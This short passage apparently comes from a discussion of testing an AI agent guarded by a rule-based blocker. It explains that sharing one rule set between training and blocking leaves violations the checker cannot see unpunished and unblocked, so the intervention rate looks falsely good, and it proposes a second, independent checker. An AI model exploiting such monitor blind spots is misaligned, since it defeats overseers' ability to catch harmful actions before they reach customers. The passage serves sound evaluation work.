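Yu's test, though, used the same rules to train the agent and to run the blocker. A violation that the checker couldn't recognise went unpunished in training and would go unblocked in use, and the intervention rate would look good despite it. The developer should therefore run the second checker twice, with the blocker off to see what the agent attempts and with it on to see what would reach the customer.
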